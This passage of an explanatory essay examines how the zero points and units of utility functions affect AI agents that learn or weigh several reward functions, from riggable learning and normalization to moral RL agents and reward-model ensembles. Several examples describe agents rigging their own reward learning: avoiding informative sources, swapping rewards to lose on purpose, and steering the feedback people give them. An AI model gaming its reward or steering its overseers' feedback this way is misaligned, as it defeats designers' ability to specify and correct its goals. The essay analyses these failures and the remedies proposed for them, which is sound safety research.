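The condition does not remove every motive to avoid learning. For example, an agent might be able to make three of one item but only one of the other, and find out which is which before it acts. With even weights on the two functions, it expects to make three of the easier item, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source would tell it that the right function counts whichever item is harder to make, the agent avoids the source, because it would then make only one item, worth 1. It does so even though the situation is symmetric between cake and death, which keeps each function's expected probability at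 0.5.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact. For example, the agent's expected probability for cake, given that cake is easy to make, must also be the same whatever the agent does.

The stronger condition also covers zero points that vary with facts outside the agent's control. For an agent with one utility function, *An extended class of utility functions* shows that adding a second function changes no decision if the agent's actions can't change that function's expected value. This can fail when the agent is uncertain between two hypotheses. Suppose again that H1 assigns 99 extra units to worlds where the library of Alexandria survived, and that the agent thinks survival has a probability of one half. It can consult a historian who will convince it of H1 if the library survived and of H2 if it did not. If it consults the historian, the extra units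 add 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 to its expected utility. If it stays evenly split between H1 and H2, they add only 24.75. The agent would therefore give up as much as 24.75 units to consult the historian, although it can't affect the library and H1's expected probability is 0.5 either way. The stronger condition fixes the probability of H1 given that the library survived, so the extra units add the same amount for every action.

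Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets the stronger condition, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the same problem for reward functions, which assign a number to each complete history. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. The banker function gives 10 to every history, and the doctor function gives 1. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

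Apart from the penalty, neither function distinguishes between the histories, so the 10 and the 1 reflect only where each function's zero point is set. Both functions favour asking the father. Adding 10 to the doctor function would make the child ask him, since 11 is more than 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn doesn't depend on its policy. With two different functions, the agent can't shift their expected probabilities. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every function it might learn. They also prove a partial converse. If a process is riggable, one can replace the functions in a way that preserves mixtures, so that the best policy for the new functions has this flaw, even if the best policy for the original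 functions didn't.

A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning the agent learns only facts about its environment that determine the right function. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals such a fact. If their answers are independent and equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, but the child can still choose whose answer counts.

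That freedom can be harmful even when constants cancel. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play white or black at chess, and the machine is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the machine can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead, while still playing its assigned side. Each reward function has an expected probability of one half either way. The machine makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

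Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents by trial and error in a small grid. Reaching money is worth 10 under the banker function, reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn costs 0.1 under both. The agent weights the functions equally until it asks a parent. When both parents would say "doctor", it learned not to ask and took the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. This result is worth −0.1 under the doctor function. The agent would have valued asking the nearer parent and fetching the stethoscope at 0.7. Adding 9 to the doctor function would reverse the choice, since asking would be worth 9.7 and not asking 9.4.

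One remedy is to define the right function by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, designers could tell a machine to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still tamper with the envelope, but tampering gives it no information about what the person would have written. In the grid, an agent that followed what the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope.

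A second remedy changes the reward functions. After each action, the designers add a correction that keeps the expected function equal to the one expected under the default policy. Suppose the default action makes the agent certain of function *R*, while another action sets the function to *R* or *R*′ by a coin toss. The correction replaces *R* with 1.5*R* − 0.5*R*′ and *R*′ with 0.5*R* + 0.5*R*′, which average to *R*. The agent can no longer expect to shift the average, but if the toss gives *R*, it works against *R*′, a function it had thought might be right.

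Both remedies require the designers to specify a lot in advance. *Reward function learning* warns that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect what people tell it. The post suggests that some rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. But the harm from a little rigging depends on the constants, as the example with a shift of 0.01 showed.

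Constants can also build up without anyone adding them, because rewards already earned are constants that no later action can change. The post describes a household robot that doesn't know whether its job is cooking or washing and can settle which by pushing levers. The robot cooks two pizzas, then goes to push the cooking lever only so that the pizzas count. If the pizzas were worth 1 under the cooking function and 0 under the washing function, moving from an even split to certainty about cooking would add 0.5 to the robot's total. An unriggable agent ignores past rewards for the same reason it ignores other constants.

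### Dividing by absolute values

Even when the agent can't influence its probabilities, zero points can matter if the rule that sets the units depends on those zero points. Suppose that under one hypothesis a dollar, an apple and a hamburger have the values 1, 2 and 3, and under another they have the values 1,010, 1,005 and 1,000. To make the functions comparable, someone multiplies each by the number that makes its largest absolute value 3. The first function doesn't change, and the second becomes 3, 2.985 and 2.970.

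The second hypothesis now has almost no influence on the agent's choice. Its best and worst options differ by about 0.03, while those of the first differ by 2. The agent would choose the hamburger unless the second hypothesis had a probability above about 98.5%. Yet the original differences between the second hypothesis's values were ordinary, with equal steps from the hamburger to the apple and from the apple to the dollar. Subtracting 1,000 from those values before rescaling would have given 3, 1.5 and 0, and the agent would then choose the dollar whenever the second hypothesis had a probability above 2/5.

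The solution is to normalize by the range, the standard deviation or another measure of spread, because these depend only on differences between values and adding a constant doesn't affect them. With equal ranges, the two functions here are mirror images, and the dollar has the higher weighted sum whenever the second hypothesis is more probable. Dividing by the largest absolute value or the sum of the absolute values doesn't solve the problem, because adding a constant can change both.

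Normalizing differences sets only the unit, however. An agent that can influence its own probabilities still needs a zero point for each function.

### Candidates for a natural zero

Perhaps value has a natural zero, as length does. The zero could be the status quo, so that each function measures how much better or worse things are than now. It could be the result of inaction, so that each function measures the difference the agent makes. Or it could be the best result the agent can achieve, so that each function measures how far an outcome falls short of it.

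Suppose a flood threatens a town. Under H1, only the town matters. Its value is 100 now and will fall to 0 unless the agent builds a dam, in which case it will fall only to 90. Under H2, only a library matters. Its value is 5 and will stay at 5 unless the agent extends the building, which raises it to 6. The agent has time for only one project, and it can make itself certain of either hypothesis without using any time or resources.

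| Zero point | Best result if certain of H1 | Best result if certain of H2 | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | −10 | 1 | Becomes certain of H2 and extends the library |
| Inaction | 90 | 1 | Becomes certain of H1 and builds the dam |
| Best achievable | 0 | 0 | Either |

Setting the zero point at either the status quo or the outcome of inaction gives the agent a motive to prefer some hypotheses regardless of which is right. With the status quo as zero, it avoids hypotheses under which things are about to get worse, even if it could prevent most of the damage. With inaction as zero, it favours hypotheses under which it can do the most, which gives it a motive to believe in emergencies.

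Setting zero at a world without any value may seem less arbitrary. Under total utilitarianism, an empty world has a total welfare of 0. Average utilitarianism needs a separate convention, because an empty world has no people to average over. Under a theory that counts only rights violations, the empty world is one of the best possible because it contains none, so every other world is at 0 or below. If most lives are good, an agent that uses this zero would rather end up convinced of total utilitarianism than of the rights theory, regardless of the arguments for each.

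Armstrong's 2015 paper also proposes shifting the zero point when an agent switches from one utility function, *u*, to another, *v*. The designers subtract from *v* the value the agent expects to achieve on *v* after the switch, and add the value it would have expected on *u* without the switch. If these values are 100 and 5, the new function is *v* − 100 + 5. The agent then expects 5 whether it switches or not, so it has no motive to cause or prevent the switch. It also needs no exchange rate between *u* and *v*, because it follows only one function at a time.

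Because of this indifference, the agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now, as Armstrong acknowledges. Suppose it can gain 0.01 on *u* by destroying resources that would have been worth 50 on *v*. The designers subtract an expected value from *v*, and the destruction lowers that expected value by 50 too, so the loss cancels and the agent destroys the resources.

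No fixed set of zero points can replace an unriggable learning process. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the first gives options A and B the values 1 and 0, while the second gives them 0 and 1. Either option is worth 0.5 while the agent is evenly split, but the agent can get 1 by making itself certain of either hypothesis. Removing the motive to become certain of the first would require the constant added to its utility function to be at least 1 lower than the constant added to the second's. Removing the motive to become certain of the second would require the reverse, so no pair of constants can remove both motives.

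An agent that ranks hypothesis–outcome pairs, as Riedener describes, fixes the zero points of its utility functions as well as their units. But such a ranking doesn't justify steering the evidence. The diner may prefer a world where eating meat is fine to one where it is wrong, but that gives her no reason to read only articles in defence of meat, because reading them doesn't change whether eating meat is wrong. If the agent can't affect which hypothesis is right, its probabilities should respond only to evidence about which one is, and the zero points then cancel.

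The harder case is a machine whose goal is to give people what they will want, since it can change what they want. If it can persuade a child to become either a banker or a doctor, its designers need to decide whether a satisfied banker is a better result than a satisfied doctor. Neither career's utility function determines this on its own, so the answer depends on the difference between their zero points, even if nobody chose that difference deliberately.

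## Learning systems that combine several reward functions, 2020 to 2026

Reinforcement learning usually uses a single reward number at each step, so a designer with several reward functions has to combine them before training starts. Ecoffet and Lehman faced this problem when they trained agents to act on both utilitarianism and deontology. They rejected the credence-weighted sum because restating one theory's values in micro-utils changes which action the sum favors. Instead, they required a theory's influence to depend only on its credence, a principle they call Proportional Say, which resembles the principle of equal say. Theories that already share a known scale can still be added together and treated as one theory.

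### Two ways to vote

The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-agent with a fixed budget. At every step, the sub-agents spend part of their budgets on votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The sub-agents learn by competing, each trying to maximize value according to its own theory. Multiplying a theory's values by ten doesn't change which votes are best for its sub-agent, so the method doesn't need a common unit of value.

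The credences have to multiply the votes rather than the budgets, because otherwise splitting a theory into versions can change the result. Suppose a vote of size x uses x² of a theory's budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism wins by √0.6 to √0.4, or about 0.77 to 0.63. But if we split deontology into two versions that agree about the case, each with a budget of 0.2, their votes total 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology wins.

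Variance voting replaces strategic votes with rescaled values. For each theory *i*, a network learns *Q*ᵢ(*a*), the total value the agent can expect under that theory if it takes action *a* now and keeps compromising between the theories afterwards. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Σᵢ *C*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*a*)/σᵢ,

where *C*ᵢ is the theory's credence. To get σᵢ, one takes the variance of *Q*ᵢ across the available actions, averages it over the situations the agent encounters, and takes the square root. Each theory's values are therefore multiplied by a unit of 1/σᵢ.

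Ecoffet and Lehman derive the second method from the first. If the sub-agents must vote honestly, each may choose only the unit and zero point of its theory's values. If each vote again deducts its square from the budget, the zero point that uses the least budget is the average value, and the largest unit the budget allows is proportional to 1/σᵢ. This is another argument for the variance rule, but it depends on deducting the square. In their main experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman deducted a vote's absolute size because training was more stable that way. The same reasoning then leads to the rule that equalizes the average distance from the median, which can set a very different exchange rate.

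The agent could also avoid the need for a unit by picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it. Ecoffet and Lehman object that such an agent would never choose a compromise and would sometimes follow a theory it considers almost certainly wrong. If the agent has a credence of 0.1% in a theory under which shutting down the internet forever is the best action, and it draws a theory at every step, it has about a 63% chance of following that theory at least once within 1,000 steps.

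### What the trolley agents did

The agents faced versions of the trolley problem in a small grid. During training, *X*, the number of people on the main track, varied from 1 to 10. Ecoffet and Lehman then recorded what each trained agent did at 300 values of *X* and 300 ways of dividing credence between the theories. They trained each version only once, so the results show broad patterns but not precise thresholds.

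In the basic task, with one person on the other track, Nash voting chose the option favored by the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the main track, because each sub-agent spent its whole budget on this one decision. When the agent faced two such problems in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the sub-agents learned to save some of their budgets if little was at stake in the first, and the number of people then had some effect on the choice. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the choice even in a single problem.

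A simplified calculation, with one choice per episode, shows why. Diverting the trolley is better by *X* − 1 under utilitarianism and worse by 1 under deontology. With two options, the standard deviation is half the difference between them. The average of (*X* − 1)² is 27 when *X* is spread evenly from 1 to 10, so σ is √27/2, or about 2.6, for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent diverts the trolley when

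0.6 × (*X* − 1)/2.6 > 0.4 × 1/0.5,

which means when *X* is above about 4.5. Writing the deontological penalty as −10 instead of −1 multiplies both the difference and σ by ten, so the threshold stays the same. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed that the agent behaved the same way with both versions.

The unit now depends on the training situations. If *X* had varied from 1 to 100, the utilitarian σ in the simplified calculation would be about 28.6, and the agent would divert the trolley only to save 40 or more people. An agent trained on larger disasters gives less weight to five lives, even though the theories and its credences in them are the same.

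The unit can also depend on the credences, because changing them can change what the agent does, and so which situations it encounters and how much the *Q*ᵢ differ between actions. Ecoffet and Lehman train another network to predict σᵢ for any division of credence, so that designers can update the credences without retraining. They also describe an environment in which the units never stabilize during learning.

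In a second task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people as a compromise, or do nothing. These options have values of −1, −2 and −*X* under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never produced the compromise, because the sub-agent for the more credible theory could always impose its preferred option. When the sub-agents had trained without knowing which theory they were up against, Nash voting occasionally produced the compromise. Variance voting produced it whenever the credences were fairly close. In the simplified calculation with five people on the track (*X* = 5), the compromise wins at any credence in utilitarianism between about 31% and 80%.

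The third task added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose:

| | Hit one bystander | Hit *X* people | Doomsday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −*X* | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Adding doomsday didn't affect Nash voting, but under variance voting the agent now did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Like the earlier option D, doomsday widens the spread of one theory's values, here utilitarianism's, and so reduces that theory's influence. In the simplified calculation, σ rises to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, the agent now needs 78% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley, up from 37%. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a designer could exclude doomsday but that, as with D, it's not obvious how to handle less clear-cut cases.

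These tasks test whether an agent responds to the stakes, whether it can compromise, and whether it ignores an option nobody wants. A weighted sum passes all three tests at any fixed unit. Whether the deontological penalty is written as −1 or −10, the agent becomes more willing to divert the trolley as the number of people on the track increases, chooses the compromise at some credences, and makes the same choice when the doomsday option is added. The tests therefore support using a fixed exchange rate but don't show which one to use. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking human experts for a common scale, or inferring one from the actions they recommend under moral uncertainty. The second method is Riedener's, and it requires experts who have the relevant preferences.

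### Moral agents in 2026

Not all later designs try to equalize the theories' influence. *Accounting for Context* keeps the weighted sum and sets aside where the theories' numbers come from. It adjusts each theory's credence separately for each action, according to how reliably the theory can judge that action. In its example, a robot has to choose between two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin that many patients may need if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. The robot has little computing power, so its forecast about the blockade may be wrong.

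In one version of the example, both theories favour the left room. Under act utilitarianism, an agent judges each act by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere, and a rule about saving lives applies to the right room. The robot begins with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. It multiplies each credence by a reliability of 0.1 wherever a judgement depends on its forecasts, and treats the rule-based judgement as fully reliable. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

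| | Left room: value | Left room: credence | Right room: value | Right room: credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot chooses the right room, although both theories rank it lower. *Accounting for Context* defends this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. In its example, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few applicants.

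The comparison fails because an admission rate has a fixed zero and unit, while these theories' values do not. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values leaves its preferences unchanged. The left room is then worth 1 under both theories and the right room 0, so the robot chooses the left room whatever the credences are. The paper proves that a weighted sum with adjustable credences can overrule a unanimous preference if one theory gives the worse option a higher value than another theory gives the better option. Moving a theory's zero point can create that condition or, as here, remove it.

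Whether the blockade will last is a question of fact, so the robot could instead include its uncertainty about this in each theory's estimate of the left room, even if it only has time for a rough guess. The credences would then be the same for both rooms, so the constants would cancel.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when it makes sense to call a learning agent's behaviour moral. They compare three designs, which also differ in how they handle scale. The oldest, from Abel and colleagues (2016), is a version of "cake or death" in which the agent can ask a companion what is right. A single reward function gives 1 for the cake if baking is right and 3 for the killings if killing is right, so the designers fixed an exchange rate between the two possibilities. Asking carries no penalty and reveals the answer, so asking first is best at any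 positive rate.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. One policy maximizes the game's own score, in which eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. Another uses rewards inferred from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, with a weight of about −0.97 on eating ghosts. Adding the two functions as written would produce an agent that eats ghosts, since −0.97 is negligible next to 200. The researchers instead have a third component choose which policy controls Pac-Man at each moment. A parameter that they set by hand governs the trade-off, taking the place of an exchange rate between the two functions. Changing it yields either an agent that leaves the ghosts alone or one that scores more points.

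Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the third design, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives the agent a separate reward function for each value and ranks the values by importance. The agent compares policies on the most important value first and uses lower-ranked values only to break ties. Multiplying any of the functions by a positive number doesn't change which policy it prefers, so it needs no exchange rate between values. But it will give up any amount of a lower-ranked value for the slightest gain in a higher-ranked one. If safety ranks above achievement, the agent prefers a policy worth 1 on safety and 0 on achievement to one worth 0.999 on safety and 1,000 on achievement.

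Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order never varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child outweighs keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The design also makes little use of probability. If designers used it to rank value hypotheses by probability, the agent would act on the most probable one and use the others only to break ties, much like a follower of "my favourite theory".

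### Averaging what 26 people want

Zilberstein and colleagues combined the preferences of 26 volunteers in their study of donor hearts. An algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave to six objectives, using an average of about 40 comparisons per person. The estimates correctly predicted about 76% of the answers to ten further questions. The researchers then averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximize the resulting function.

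The average weights add up to 1 and include 0.37 for years of life gained per heart, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues describe their two conventions for scaling the weights as equivalent, but the earlier example with four objectives showed that this holds only for one person at a time. The choice of convention can change an average across people. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two objectives and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average is (0.75, 0.25), a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, the weights are (1, 0) and about (0.71, 0.71), and the average is about (0.85, 0.35), a ratio of 2.4 to 1. A policy that loses 0.1 on the first objective and gains 0.27 on the second lowers the weighted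 sum under the first convention but raises it under the second.

The study also scales every objective to run from 0 to 1, and the ranges chosen affect the average weights. Suppose Ann cares only about the distance hearts travel, and Bob cares equally about distance and years of life when each is measured over its range. If each person's weights add up to 1, Ann's are 1 and 0 and Bob's are 1/2 and 1/2, so the average gives distance three times the weight of years of life. Now suppose the researchers double the range for distance. One step on the new scale covers twice as many miles, so Bob's weight for distance has to be twice his weight for years of life. His weights become 2/3 and 1/3, while Ann's stay the same. Converted back to the original scale, the new average gives distance only 2.5 times the weight of years of life. Both people would still answer every question the same way, but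 the policy would make different trade-offs.

Zilberstein and colleagues chose the average partly because it maximizes total welfare. It does so once each person's utility function has a unit, but that gives no reason to prefer one unit to another.

The zero point affects the study's measure of success. In simulations based on historical transplant records, the trained policy achieved a utility of 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current American policy and 0.466 for an ideal policy with perfect foresight. The researchers conclude that their policy reached 95% of the ideal and the current one 66%. Adding 1 to every utility would change these figures to 98% and 89% without changing any preference. The new policy closes about 84% of the gap between the current and ideal policies, a figure that doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit.

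### Reward models and their averages

Developers of language models also learn reward functions from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices. Because people compare only a limited number of responses, many developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the average score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of measuring how uncertain such scores are. In one common type of ensemble, the members are small networks that share a pretrained language model. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation of their scores is the measure of uncertainty.

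The standard training method gives the scores a unit. It assumes that if a response *y* has the score *r*(*y*), people choose *y* over another response *y*′ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))).

A response whose score leads by 1 has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Doubling a model's scores therefore changes its predictions, which developers can check against people's choices. *RewardUQ* groups predictions by probability and measures the gap between each group's probability and how often people made the predicted choice.

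The check doesn't prevent scores from growing during training. Training lowers a model's loss, which is smaller when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. If the model already ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. The size of its scores then depends on when training stops and on any penalties the developers add. *RewardUQ* restrains this growth in its ensemble by penalizing each member for moving its parameters far from their starting values.

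A second penalty concerns the zero point. The formula for the probability uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the prediction, but it can change the measured uncertainty. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 102 and 100. Both prefer the first response by the same amount. The averages are 52 and 50, but the standard deviation is about 71 for each response, so the ensemble appears very uncertain about which is better. *RewardUQ* penalizes each member when its scores for a pair don't add up to 0, which pulls both members towards scores of 1 and −1 and removes the false disagreement.

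Averaging is easy to justify when all the members learn from the same people's comparisons, as in these ensembles, because they all estimate one function, in a unit that the choices help to fix. It is harder to justify when the members represent different values or different groups of people. Suppose one reward model learns from a group that picks response A over response B 90% of the time, and another learns from a group that picks B 60% of the time. If each model matches its group's choices exactly, the first scores A about 2.2 higher and the second scores B about 0.4 higher, so A has the higher average. B would have the higher average only if the second model's scores were multiplied by more than about 5.4.

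The second group may care little about the difference between A and B, or its members may care a great deal but disagree with one another or answer carelessly. Each case produces the same choice frequencies and the same scores. Both models can therefore predict people's choices perfectly without showing how much each group has at stake.
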